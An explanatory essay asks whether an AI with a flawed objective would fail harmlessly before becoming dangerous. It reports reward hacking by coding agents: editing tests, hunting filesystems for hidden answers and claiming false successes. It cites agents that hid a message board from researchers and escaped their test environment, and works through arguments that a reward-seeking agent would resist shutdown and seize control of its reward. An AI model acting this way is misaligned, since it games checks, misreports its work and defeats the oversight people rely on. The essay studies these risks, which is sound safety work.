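# Would an AI with a flawed objective break down before it became dangerous?

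## What the question asks

Developers train most current AI systems rather than writing out rules for them. They let a system attempt tasks many times, score the attempts, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score seldom captures everything the developers want. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI, disagree about the consequences. Some expect a system with a flawed objective to fail, stall or expose its flaw well before it could do anything catastrophic. Others expect it to keep pursuing the wrong goal very competently.

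People use "it might break first" to mean two different events, so the disagreement is easy to muddle. Breaking first, in either sense, does not by itself make a system safe.

### Training on a score

The problem is plainest in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) writes the reward as a function of the state the system was in, the action it took and the state that followed. Training pushes the system toward behaviour that collects more reward. A system's trained objective is the score or feedback that training pushes it to increase.

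A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs software for its user. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team makes training tasks for its own coding agent. The team starts with a repair that programmers have already made to a real project and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It then returns the project to its broken state and has the agent repair it. A script runs the tests and returns pass or fail, which is the agent's only reward. Before using a script, the team checks that it fails on the broken version and passes on the repaired one.

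The tests stand in for whether the program now does what its owner wants, which nobody can measure directly. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls such stand-ins proxies; user ratings, for example, are a proxy for helpful conversation. Proxies err in both directions. A test can pass a wrong solution, which reinforces a bad habit, or fail a right one, which discourages a good habit. The Qwen Team found tests that checked something unrelated to the stated task, and tests that required a typo as the correct output. Even a careful test checks only the finished code, so an agent that copied the repair from somewhere earns the same reward as one that worked it out.

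Training can also make the proxy less reliable. In ordinary programming, passing tests may be a good enough sign that code works, but it may stop being one once training has selected whatever scores highest from thousands of attempts.

### A change of situation

After training, people use the system in conditions that differ from those it was trained in, which researchers call distribution shift. A coding agent trained on public projects with tidy tests may end up working in a company's private code, with no tests, unfamiliar tools and live passwords in a configuration file. Sometimes the system causes the shift itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated woodcutter that, as it grew more skilled, cut down the forest its reward depended on.

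After such a change, a system may keep or lose its skills, and it may also keep or lose the intended goal. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed treating these as two separate dimensions, and *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defined each. A system has capability robustness if, in the new situation, it still performs well at whatever its behaviour appears to aim for. It has objective robustness if that apparent aim still fits the objective it was trained on. "Aim" and "goal" describe behaviour here. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to want to reach one.

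Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system's skills carry over to new situations but the intended goal does not. Researchers have produced it in small game-playing agents. It can happen even if the training score was right. For example, an agent that has only ever seen working code and passing tests together has had no chance to learn which of the two it should pursue. So an objective can go wrong because the score misses what people want, or because the system learns something else from a sound score.

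### Breaking the objective and breaking down

Suppose the coding agent meets a bug that it cannot fix.

An AI with a flawed objective may get stuck in a useless loop. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied nearly 43,000 sessions in which programmers at Meta used coding agents, and an automatic classifier found loops in 5.21% of them. Typically, the agent made the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row. More persistence does not necessarily help. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, the agents in 82% of failed recoveries kept going without real progress, either repairing the wrong problem again or repeating a strategy that had already failed.

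An AI whose objective is to pass tests may edit the tests so that they pass, and then stop. The Qwen Team reviewed training runs of one of their models and found that it tampered with the tests in 3.69% of them and with the surrounding evaluation software in 8.25%. The runs with tampering passed less often than average, perhaps only because agents tamper more on tasks they would have failed anyway.

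An AI with a flawed objective may also competently seek access that nobody gave it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models hard programming problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway. The attempts escalated from searching the project's history for the official fix, to inspecting the database where the version-control software stores its files, to searching the whole filesystem for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers, and does not consider it a sign of intelligence. That may well be right, but a learned shortcut can still take skill to carry out.

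The looping agent has broken down because it no longer acts competently toward any goal. The agent that edits the tests has broken the objective by getting the score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and the agent that searches the filesystem for the hidden answer does the same by a longer route. Exploiting a flaw in how success is scored is usually called reward hacking, and it can leave all of an agent's skills intact. The idea that an AI might break first is therefore reassuring if it would break down like the looping agent, but not if it would break the objective, which is the problem in question.

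Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to distinguish a system that has broken down from one that is competently pursuing the wrong goal. They compare two explanations for a record of the system's behaviour, τ: either the system is an "agent" that acts to increase some reward function R, or it is a "device" that follows a policy which nothing has optimised. They calculate the probability of the record under each explanation, P(τ | agent) and P(τ | device), by averaging over all candidate reward functions and all candidate devices, weighted by their prior plausibility. If the system earns little of the intended reward but P(τ | agent) is higher on average, the system is still competent but is pursuing something else. If the device explanation fits better, the natural reading is that the system has broken down. The researchers calculated these probabilities explicitly only for a simple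 grid world, and nobody could list every possible reward function for a real coding agent.

Shah and colleagues use a rougher test that is easier to apply. A system is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, gets it to do the task well. If rewording the instruction gets the agent to fix the bug, the agent already had the skill. If the agent can't fix the bug even with such tuning, they would call this a failure of capability, however skillfully the agent then edited the tests. Such an agent has failed at the intended task without breaking down, and its remaining skill matters more to the question of danger than its inability to fix the bug.

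A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, commenting on Hubinger's definitions, saw no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness and expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and computing power. In the discussion under Mikulik's note, one researcher granted that people can't distinguish mistakes from preferences by behaviour alone, but pointed out that they can usually tell incompetence from a wrong aim, and that experiments can help them.

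The distinction matters because the risks differ. Langosco and colleagues argue that a system that loses its capabilities can only cause accidents through incompetence, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Accidents can also be severe if the system that breaks down is running something important. Mikulik concluded that, for some systems, total confusion in a new situation would be preferable to competence.

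Breakdown may not last as a safeguard, though. Developers work hard to stop agents from looping because customers don't want to pay for ones that do. Nanda and colleagues built a monitor that sends a stuck agent a corrective message, and reported that about 90% of the sessions that received a single message recovered. Repairs like this restore the agent's skills without changing its trained objective.

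### Two thresholds

The question is whether, as an AI system becomes more capable, the flaw in its objective would show in its behavior before the system acquires a dangerous capability, as one would hope. A dangerous capability means enough skill in some domain to cause catastrophic harm if that skill is misdirected.

There is some evidence that the effects of a flawed objective can worsen sharply once an AI passes a certain level of capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four simulated environments with faulty rewards and varied how capable the agents were. More capable agents typically earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly past a capability threshold and the true reward dropped sharply. The flaw did show, but only in agents that were capable enough, and the weaker agents gave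 less warning of it.

Real systems fit this picture only roughly. A system may be expert at breaking into computers and poor at biology, so the danger mark sits at a different height in each domain. The flaw mark also moves with the task. The attempts that Gui recorded clustered on the hardest problems. Even a single model's capability is hard to place, because it depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran small coding models in different harnesses, and one model solved 63 of 100 tasks in one harness and 19 in another. A model that seems too weak to be dangerous may therefore become dangerous in a different harness.

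Even if the flaw shows before the AI becomes dangerous, that protects people only if the failure stays harmless as the system grows more capable, or if someone notices and corrects the flaw in time.

| | The failure is harmless | The failure is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaw shows before dangerous capability** | The coding agent loops, or edits its tests and stops. Safe later only if people correct the flaw or it stays harmless. | The agent breaks into a system it has no right to use. The damage is limited, and people may learn from it. |
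| **Flaw shows after dangerous capability** | The agent could do catastrophic harm but stalls or stops. Safety depends on every such failure taking this form. | The agent uses dangerous skills to get its score. Catastrophe is possible. |

An early failure can be hard to notice. In *Failure as a Process*, 26% of failed runs included a fabricated success, so a failing agent may still hand over work that looks finished. Evaluators looking for flaws also rely mostly on automatic scoring, and NIST, the American standards agency, warns that this scoring must itself resist gaming by the models under test. An early failure went unnoticed in 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI set up an unauthorised message board. Researchers dealing with a server outage wiped the board without knowing it existed, Axios reported in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Within two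 days the agents had found another way to communicate, and they later broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Correcting a flawed objective can work, at least for a while. The Qwen Team filtered out badly specified tasks and monitored how their agents reached each solution. Across three sets of programming problems, the share that the agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model becomes more capable, so the checks have to improve along with the model.

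### Where the views divide

The view that an AI with a flawed objective would break down before it became dangerous comes in three forms. The first is that an AI with a badly wrong goal would not be competent enough to be dangerous. The second is that an AI able to cheat its objective would do so and then stop. The most complete way to cheat is wireheading, the extreme form of reward hacking in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. The third is that faulty AIs would fail early and visibly, giving people warning shots, or failures short of catastrophe that alert them to the danger.

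The opposing view is that an AI competently pursuing a narrow wrong goal is enough to cause a catastrophe. On this view, early good behaviour proves little, because a system might behave well while it is weak and then act on different goals once it is strong. This change is known as a treacherous turn.

The two sides disagree on four questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether an AI with a wrong goal also loses abilities. The second is whether failures become less coherent, varying more from one attempt to the next, as models improve and tasks get longer. The third is whether AIs that cheat their objectives stay harmless while they do it. The fourth is whether developers notice early failures and, if so, whether they correct the underlying flaw or only the particular instance.

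## The case that an AI with a badly wrong goal would be too flawed to be dangerous

An early version of this argument came out of a 2006 dispute over a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist. In 2001, Hibbard had suggested designing superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more intelligent than any human, to love humanity. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more capable machines as the source of their reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, criticised the plan in a draft book chapter. He asked whether such a machine would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human, and whether it would end up filling the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

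Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the scenario contradicts itself by assuming that an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy can't tell a smiley from a human face, a distinction even a simple neural network can learn.

An AI would need an accurate picture of how people think to take control of a country, let alone a galaxy, against their wishes. It seems odd that an AI could understand people that well and still be wrong about what makes them happy.

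### Telling things apart and sorting them

Hibbard and Yudkowsky debated the question in June 2006, in emails headed *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard pressed Yudkowsky to choose between claiming that reinforcement learning fails to produce intelligence and claiming that it produces intelligence that is unfriendly to people. Yudkowsky's chapter had told a story about a US Army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but learned to detect cloudy days. Hibbard thought this was simply a failure of intelligence, and that a superintelligent machine wouldn't make such a mistake.

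Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was confusing two abilities, telling pictures apart and sorting them into categories. Any capable system can tell a smiley from a human smile, because the two pictures differ, but it may still put them in the same category. Suppose a system is trained on three human smiles labelled "good" and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car labelled "bad". It is then given eighteen new items, including human smiles, smileys, galaxies and tiny factories. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort these items into good and bad, and the fifteen labels alone rule out none of them, so something in the system's design has to favour one. A rule that admits only human smiles fits the labels perfectly, and so does a rule that also admits smileys. Yudkowsky argued that more computing power wouldn't help the system work out which rule the programmers had in mind, because the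 new pictures don't contain that information.

Hibbard answered that people agree widely on how to classify things, and that nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent system would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. Of a system that couldn't learn this, he wrote, "If it isn't intelligent, it isn't a threat." By then he had given up on hard-wiring machines to recognize human happiness and wanted them to keep relearning what it looks like.

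Hibbard's answer depends heavily on the AI being rewarded for agreeing with people. Such an AI may well come to agree with them, but it would then be safe because someone chose the right reward, and its intelligence would only help it reach agreement. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that the AI needs some criterion for what counts as agreement, and that tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might meet it.

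### Loosemore's argument

Hibbard pointed to a contradiction in the scenario but did not work out what would happen to a machine that contained it. Eight years later, Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College in New York, worked this out in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is an AI whose goal is to maximise human happiness, so it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure.

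Loosemore thinks people find the nanny believable because they picture only one kind of machine, which he calls canonical logical AI. Its knowledge consists of symbols that each stand for something in the world, and logical rules combine these symbols into statements with some degree of truth. Another part of the machine holds its goals, which are statements of the same kind, and a utility function, which assigns each possible state of the world a number for how much the AI prefers it. The AI chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

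EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Here P(*s* | *a*) is the AI's estimate of the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, U(*s*) is the utility of that state, and the sum is over all states.

Loosemore argues that the nanny also needs a "doctrine of logical infallibility" to go ahead with the drip. Once it has reached a conclusion, it can't consider that its own reasoning may have gone wrong. Its programmers can tell it that the drip is plainly the result of a design error, and it will reply that it doesn't care. But a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable would know that it was fallible, so it would have to act on a doctrine it knew to be false. It would know that many of its abstract symbols have no clear meaning, that its probabilities contain errors, and that its conclusions may depend on where it had to cut a long search short.

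Designers could try to catch such errors with what Loosemore calls checking code, which compares the AI's goals with what the programmers say they intended. In a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes at length, Yudkowsky considered this an extremely good idea, but one that could still go wrong. If the AI prefers whatever makes its programmers most satisfied with its code, rewiring their brains may satisfy them more than any improvement to the code would.

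Loosemore found it baffling that an AI would rewire its programmers to get their approval, since an AI that must check with them before it acts would have to check before rewiring them. He is right about an AI that treats asking permission as a requirement for every action. But the AI in Yudkowsky's example tries to increase the amount of approval it gets, and it counts a "yes" from a rewired programmer the same as any other.

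Loosemore concludes that a logical AI would notice the contradiction in its design, rebuild itself to remove it, and put the checking code in the most secure place it could. In an online discussion of his argument, he added that the drip was unlikely to be the AI's only blunder. An AI that misread its instructions this grossly had probably done so throughout its development, he argued, and would have been too stupid to become powerful.

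### Finding the weak premise

Hibbard's and Loosemore's points can form a single argument:

1. An AI can cause a catastrophe against human resistance only if it understands the world very well, people included.
2. An AI that understood people this well would know that its designers did not want the drip.
3. It would treat the mismatch between its plan and their wishes as an error of its own.
4. It would correct the error if it could. If it couldn't, the same fault would spoil its reasoning about other things.
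5. An AI with such a widespread fault would never have become powerful.

If all five are true, a powerful AI does not pursue a badly wrong goal.

Loosemore's critics mostly accept that the AI would know what its designers wanted, but they reject premise 3, the claim that it would treat the mismatch as its own error. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, explains Yudkowsky's view that the AI would listen to the programmers' protests, understand them and revise its beliefs about what the programmers want, but carry on because nobody programmed it to want the same things. In the formula above, the protests change P but not U. Although the programmers made a mistake when they wrote U, the drip still has the highest expected utility, so the AI can go ahead without believing it is infallible.

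In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky argues that people find this hard to accept because they imagine a ghost in the machine, with good sense of its own, that reads the code and can decline to follow it if it looks wrong. He had put it more bluntly to Hibbard in 2006, writing that the AI isn't given the code to look over, because "The AI *is* the code."

Programmers who told an AI to adopt their real intentions once it was clever enough to understand them would still have to spell out what counts as their real intentions, because they would have to build in the instruction while the AI was too weak to understand it. If they got this slightly wrong, the mature AI would pursue the slightly wrong version. It might understand the mistake better than they did, but that understanding would not correct its goal.

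Loosemore didn't think this answered his objection. He insisted that he was accusing the machine of being inconsistent by its own standards, and that this had nothing to do with human values. The machine knew that its action would defeat the purpose its goal was supposed to serve. If its design permits that when the goal is human happiness, he asked, why doesn't the same thing happen with a million other goals? An AI that kept producing plans at odds with their own purpose would be useless, he argued.

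This is his best point, and the most promising answer to it is that an AI gets different feedback about means than about ends. If it has a wrong idea of how to mend a pump, the pump stays broken, and the AI can learn from that whatever its final goal is. But an AI with the wrong final goal can succeed at everything it tries and never encounter anything it would count as a failure. *Complexity of value*, an online reference article, gives a further reason to expect that an AI could be good at means while wrong about ends. It argues that finding the truth has a common core, so a system that learns to get right answers on many kinds of problem will tend to get them right on new kinds. It also argues that human values have no such simple core, so a system that behaves well on three kinds of problem may behave badly on a fourth. This is a thesis rather than a measurement, but it would explain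 how an AI that is right about pumps could still be wrong about happiness.

Developers routinely correct an AI's goal from outside, but Yudkowsky worried that they can correct only what they see. An AI rewarded for smiles can't build microscopic smileys while it is still weak, so it can earn its reward only by making real people smile, and nobody gets the chance to mark the smileys as wrong. He repeated the point in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), writing that early on the experiment seems to confirm that the method works.

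Premise 5, the claim that a faulty AI would never become powerful, is true of only some faults. Training tends to remove faults that lower the score, and an agent that gets stuck in loops will not accomplish much until someone fixes it. But training does not remove a wrong goal that earns a high score.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Philosophers have made a related objection that doesn't depend on a particular machine design. It concerns the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. The argument's premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. It concludes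 that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

Some critics think the two premises of the argument for AI risk are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise, that an AI could escape human control, requires general intelligence, which resembles human intelligence but exceeds it in almost every domain. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the premises use the word differently, the conclusion doesn't follow.

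Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't rescue the argument. A generally intelligent AI could reflect on its goals, as humans do, and might revise them on ethical grounds. Someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could come to see that as a poor way to spend a life. An AI with only instrumental intelligence couldn't reflect on its goals, but it isn't clear how it would become a threat to everyone. A chess program, for example, can beat any human at chess but can't do anything else.

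The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he uses the stock example of an AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips. He grants that the AI could reflect on this goal, but argues that it would judge any other goal by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching to the preservation of ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the AI would usually decide not to switch. Häggström allows exceptions. For example, the AI would change its goal if a stronger AI offered it a mountain of paperclips in return.

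Müller and Cannon also asked why a superintelligent Go player could work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that killing them is bad. Häggström answers that it could consider both thoughts. If "bad" means fewer wins at Go, a very intelligent player would see that killing everyone isn't bad when the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means more suffering, the player could agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

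Häggström concedes that this might be wrong if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that all of them are true. But he admits that his argument is slightly circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal.

One of the two philosophers posted their paper online for criticism under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. A reader pointed to AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for an extremely intelligent agent that keeps a fixed goal however well it reasons. The reply in the paper's defence was that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show that an AI could reason about them and leave them unchanged. Humans may be a better counterexample. Another reader pointed out that generally intelligent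 people have spent years pursuing goals as different as proving Fermat's last theorem and exterminating other peoples. Reflection evidently doesn't lead everyone to the same goals, even though human brains are very similar.

Müller and Cannon accept that an instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They dispute only that it would threaten the survival of humanity. But an AI can have a dangerous capability in one domain without exceeding human ability in every domain, including ethics. The chessboard comparison is also less convincing now, because the coding models that Gui tested searched the surrounding filesystem for answers when their task was to solve a programming problem.

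### When one network learns both goals and knowledge

Much of this dispute assumed a machine whose goal is separate from its knowledge. Loosemore thought that was the wrong kind of machine to worry about. He contrasted canonical logical AI with what he called swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Individual elements need not have a clear meaning. The machine's motives arise from the same process as its thoughts, so they take in a great deal of context. He said that nobody had built a generally intelligent logical AI, while the roughly seven billion humans then alive were all swarm relaxation intelligences.

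Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots and coding agents, are closer to the design Loosemore prefers. The same learned numbers encode both their knowledge and their tendencies to act, and no line of code states a goal for them to take literally. His expectation about context has also held up fairly well. A chatbot asked how to make a friend happy will suggest a visit or a phone call rather than a dopamine drip.

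Premise 2, that a capable AI would know what its designers wanted, therefore looks stronger than it did in 2014. Whether premise 3 holds, that the AI would treat a mismatch as its own error, now depends on how the AI is trained. Developers can reward a model for acting on what people mean, and the model already has much of the understanding it needs to do so. But the reward is still a score, which can be as literal as any logical AI's utility function. If cheating earns a high score, training strengthens the tendency to cheat without removing the knowledge that nobody wanted it. Some models will admit, when asked, that a cheat was not what the user wanted.

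Loosemore's own examples of network-like intelligences, human minds, suggest the same thing, since some people understand perfectly well what others want and harm them anyway.

The change of design also weakens the other side's arguments. Häggström's paperclip maximiser protects its goal because it judges every proposed change by that definite goal. A network with a jumble of learned tendencies may have no such definite goal to protect, so its aims could drift, for better or worse, as it reasons or as its developers retrain it.

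Premise 4, that an uncorrected fault would spoil the AI's reasoning about other things, is somewhat more plausible if the same learned numbers in the network serve both goals and knowledge, because training that distorts the goals might then damage the knowledge too. Loosemore could only argue from logic that a fault would spread this way, but researchers can now test whether it does. The small game-playing agents described earlier kept their skills while pursuing the wrong goal, which is evidence against his view. However, those agents had no understanding of people that a wrong goal could conflict with.

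## The case that an AI able to cheat its objective would cheat and then stop

An AI with a wrong goal might also be harmless because it is clever enough to find the easiest way to get a high score. An AI that can take over the world can presumably change the number that records its own reward, which looks far easier than taking over. Once the number is as high as it can go, the AI would seem to have nothing left to do.

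### The Lebowski theorem

In a tweet, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed what he called the Lebowski theorem, that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function." The name refers to the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero avoids effort. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek, and gives the example of the paperclip AI giving up on paperclips for the machine equivalent of drinking cocktails on a beach. It also quotes an earlier version of the idea from Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*. In the novel, machines above a certain level of intelligence first work out whether it is easier to do a task or to get out of it, and some play stupid so that people will leave them alone.

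Writers sympathetic to Bach's joke have turned it into a serious argument. One example is the machine from the dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky, which earns its reward from human smiles. Filling the galaxy with microscopic smileys would take the machine a very long time, and people would try to stop it. It could instead show its cameras a recording of smiling faces, raise the counter that records smiles, or rewrite its code so that the reward is always the largest number the computer can store. These writers argue that for any catastrophic plan, some form of wireheading is faster and more likely to work, so an AI that compares its options will choose to wirehead.

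Critics often answer that a capable AI would know that a higher counter isn't a real smile, and so would reject the cheat. Supporters reply that if developers can get an AI to care about real smiles, they can presumably also get it to care about not endangering anyone. If they can't, they shouldn't count on it caring about real smiles either. The critics' best answer is that developers have many safeguards to get right, and a single failure could cause a catastrophe. The supporters are probably right that cheating would tempt many badly designed AIs, but that doesn't settle what those AIs would do afterward.

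Another version of the argument concerns AIs still in training. An AI becomes capable gradually, and it may discover how to hack its reward long before it becomes superintelligent, at which point it would have no reason to improve further. Wireheading would then be a safeguard, and researchers who made rewards harder to tamper with might make matters worse by removing it. But developers want AIs that do useful work. If an AI wireheads during training, they will block the cheat and train another, so they will remove the safeguard themselves whatever safety researchers do.

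The theorem also assumes that an AI would mind hard work. People dislike effort, but an agent that only maximises reward has no reason to avoid a difficult plan unless the difficulty lowers its expected reward, for example by making the plan too slow or likely to fail. Otherwise, the agent can cheat first and then carry out the difficult plan as well.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what several kinds of ideal agent would do if they could control what they observed. They based the agents on the AIXI design mentioned earlier. Each agent considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by how plausible it found it at the start, and takes the action with the highest expected future utility. No real computer could run such an agent, but the design lets researchers study what a given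 goal would lead to if the agent's intelligence were not a limit.

Each agent has access to a delusion box, an imaginary device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step, the agent acts on the world and writes a program, *d*, for the box to run. If the world outputs *o*ᵉ, the agent observes *d*(*o*ᵉ) instead. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

One of the agents is a reinforcement learner, which receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ from honest work if it does. Using the box is worth at least P, since the reward is 1 whenever the box exists. Honest work is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent assumes that it would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent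 will therefore cheat at the latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

For example, if honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds confident that the box is there.

Ring and Orseau argue that two of the other agents would also use the box. A goal-seeking agent, which aims to observe certain things, would have the box display them. A prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility by guessing its next observation correctly, would have the box produce something easy to guess. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as it can, would mostly leave the box alone, because observations it wrote itself would teach it very little.

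So far this supports Bach, but cheating affects the agents differently. The goal-seeker and the predictor replace their observations with invented ones, so they can no longer see the world around them. The reinforcement learner needs to overwrite only the reward, so it can cheat its objective without breaking down and go on observing everything else. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

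These agents were also immortal, so they had nothing to lose by cheating. Ring and Orseau next allowed the environment to rewrite an agent's code. In the simple case they analyse, the reinforcement learner either keeps its original code or becomes a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. The best possible reinforcement learner gets full reward for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only purpose is to survive. The goal-seeker might also look for a safe place before using the box, and could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

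An agent whose only goal is to survive doesn't need to conquer anything. Ring and Orseau show that in some environments it stops exploring to avoid being modified, and so may never learn things that would have helped it. But even in this early formal work, the agent that cheated still had a goal afterwards, which was to survive.

### Valuing a signal and valuing the world

All three agents that used the box valued something about their own observations. An agent could instead value a state of the world, as represented in its own model. An agent that values a high reading on a smile counter gains by tampering with the counter, but one that values people smiling does not, because its model shows that no more people are smiling.

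In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposed building agents of this second kind as the natural way to avoid wireheading. Such an agent needs an accurate model of the world, but Hibbard thought an agent without one would have much simpler problems anyway, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself.

This solution prevents wireheading, but it also removes the reason to expect that the AI would cheat and then stop. If an AI values paperclips in the world, a false count gives it no paperclips, so it will prefer to make real ones. An online commenter suggested that it might still stop if it decided that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, but nobody would want to rely on that for safety.

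In a theoretical paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that when an AI is capable enough, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe. If they are right, the mostly harmless cheats seen so far would be a poor guide to what much more capable systems will do.

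The Lebowski theorem is therefore about AIs that value the signal. Even these AIs may not stop, though, because a signal can be interrupted.

### Protecting the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) develops the best-known argument that wireheading would be dangerous. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument using a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The designers hope the AI will learn to make the world better.

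The AI has to work out where its reward comes from. The reward could be the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera, and both theories fit everything the AI has seen. The AI can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the AI will conclude that it should control what reaches the camera. Showing it more examples of good and bad worlds wouldn't help, because every example also reaches it through the camera.

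The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent can think of explanations for its reward at least as well as a human can.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and understands when information is worth paying for.
3. It isn't so strongly biased toward the intended explanation that it never seriously considers the other one.
4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
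5. An agent with a wide enough range of actions probably has some way to take lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can usually beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win, including a struggle with humans over resources.

The podcast's hosts put Bach's objection to Cohen, asking why such an agent wouldn't just change its own code, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day, and that a day of perfect reward is worth much less than perfect reward forever. The agent might well hack itself, but it would also need to make sure nobody could undo the hack.

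The University of Oxford's summary of the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, describes an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera. The agent would be like a heroin addict whose mind still worked perfectly, and it might eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. It could always use more energy to protect its sensors a little better, even from a comet. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent would compete with people for energy and win, leaving none for growing food.

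An AI that has wireheaded also no longer does any work for its owners, so they have good reason to switch it off. Stopping quietly is therefore a risky way for it to keep its reward.

On the podcast, Cohen doubted that the argument applied to agents that are only somewhat advanced. An agent that can't yet take over would be shut down for doing anything that looks bad, so tampering would be a poor plan for it. The risk of being shut down also gives an agent that looks ahead a reason not to cheat visibly until it is strong enough to get away with it. People might never see the harmless wireheading that the Lebowski theorem predicts.

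### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent gains more from protecting its reward if it gives more weight to the future. A simple calculation, which isn't from Cohen and colleagues, illustrates this.

Suppose an AI has taken control of its reward and receives 1 at every step. It values each step at a fraction g of the step before, where g is called the discount factor. Between one step and the next, there is a probability p that someone shuts it down for good. The total value it expects is

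1 + g(1 − p) + g²(1 − p)² + … = 1 / (1 − g(1 − p))

Now suppose the AI can cut the chance of a shutdown from 1 in 100 per step to 1 in 10,000, but only through a gamble that leads to immediate shutdown if it fails. The last column shows the lowest chance of success at which the gamble is worth taking.

| Discount factor g | Value if p = 0.01 | Value if p = 0.0001 | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
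| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.99 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99.0 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 909 | 10% |

A short-sighted agent, with g at 0.5, gains almost nothing from protection and would gamble only if it were nearly certain to win, so it might cheat and then stop. A far-sighted agent, with g at 0.999, gets ten times as much value with the same protection as without it, so it would gamble even if its chance of winning were only slightly better than one in ten.

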